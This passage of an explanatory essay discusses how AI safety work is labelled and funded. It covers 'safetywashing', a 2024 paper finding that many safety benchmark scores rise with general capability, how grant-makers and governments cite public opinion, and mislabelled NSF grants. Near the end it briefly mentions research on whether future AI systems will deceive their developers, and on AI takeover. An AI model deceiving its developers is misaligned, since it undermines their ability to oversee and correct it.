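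In these cases, ethics and alignment teams lost out to cost-cutting or product work, but not visibly to each other. A manager with ten "responsible AI" posts could still give all ten to alignment researchers and none to people who test for bias. Outsiders probably wouldn't know, because companies seldom publish staffing by field.

### Safetywashing

"Safetywashing" means presenting ordinary product or capability work as safety. The term is modelled on "greenwashing". Critics had earlier accused companies of "ethics washing" when they set up ethics boards with little power. Unclear labels make safetywashing easier because a company can choose a meaning of "safety" that fits work it already planned to do. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to make fewer factual errors can charge more for it and also report the work as safety research. A reader worried about losing control of AI may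 be reassured, even though the work does nothing about that danger.

In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. On many of the safety tests, more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore train a larger model, change nothing else, and truthfully report that its safety score had improved. Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to aim at progress that doesn't come automatically with greater ability.

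One reply is that work can be profitable and still make people safer. A self-driving car that drives better in fog is a better product and less likely to kill someone. A medical chatbot that invents fewer facts is safer for patients, and it would be odd not to call that improvement "safety" just because the hospital also prefers it. Companies are also more likely to keep paying for safety work that helps their business.

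This reply is right about many individual projects, but it doesn't excuse using a total misleadingly. If a company announces that it spends $50 million a year on safety, it should be able to list the dangers the money reduces and say which projects it would have paid for anyway. The same test applies to grant-makers, though they have no product to sell. When Open Philanthropy filed its NSF grant under risks from advanced AI, it may have hoped that methods for making self-driving cars reliable would later help with more capable systems. That hope is reasonable, but someone who saw only the total wouldn't know about it.

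### Whether public confusion moves the money

Public confusion could misdirect funding only if donors or officials shared it, or acted on the wishes of people who did. Coefficient gives neither as a reason for its expansion. It cites rapid progress in model capabilities, the revenue growth of AI companies, and experts who think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected. It also expects new donors, and wants organisations ready to use their money. Its published reasons may be incomplete, but a grant-maker with about 70 people working on AI safety is unlikely to confuse alignment with bias.

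Humanity AI appealed to public opinion when it announced its first shared grants. It cited Pew Research Center findings that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI and that 55% wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. Neither finding is about bias or extinction, so an alignment organisation could cite the same figures in its own announcement. The foundations had been funding work on AI's harms for years before these polls, so they more likely used the figures to justify a decision than to reach one.

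The British government used public opinion in much the same way to justify alignment research. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called a lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to people adopting AI, and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". Such research may reassure people who fear that AI will act against its users' wishes, but it offers little reassurance to those who fear that AI will take their jobs or leak their medical records. Narayan cited a general distrust of AI to support spending on one particular field, but his statement doesn't show that the distrust caused the spending.

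Wording has affected how American officials sort research. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz released a report claiming that 3,483 NSF grants promoted DEI or Marxist ideas. The list of grants became public the following February, and a ProPublica analysis found that many of them had nothing to do with either. Some were about plant biodiversity and seemed to be on the list because their descriptions included the word "diversity". In NCSA's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*, one researcher whose grant was listed protested that his project was "not espousing class warfare".

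Education Week (2025) reports that slightly more than half of the grants the NSF had cancelled by that May were on Cruz's list. This overlap shows how a researcher could lose her funding because of a crude reading of a word, but it doesn't prove that the list caused the cancellations, or that the mislabelled grants were among those cancelled. Politicians and their staff did the reading, and they were looking for a kind of work they opposed. The public's failure to tell alignment from ethics played no visible part.

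Confusion could matter more if the new donors Coefficient expects know little about the field. One might give to "AI safety" after reading about a chatbot that harmed a child, and end up funding research on whether future systems will deceive their developers. Another might give to "responsible AI" hoping to prevent an AI takeover. Evidence that this happens could come from a survey asking donors what they think their grants pay for, or from a legislator who votes money for one field thinking it is the other. Without such evidence, the link between public confusion and funding is conjecture.
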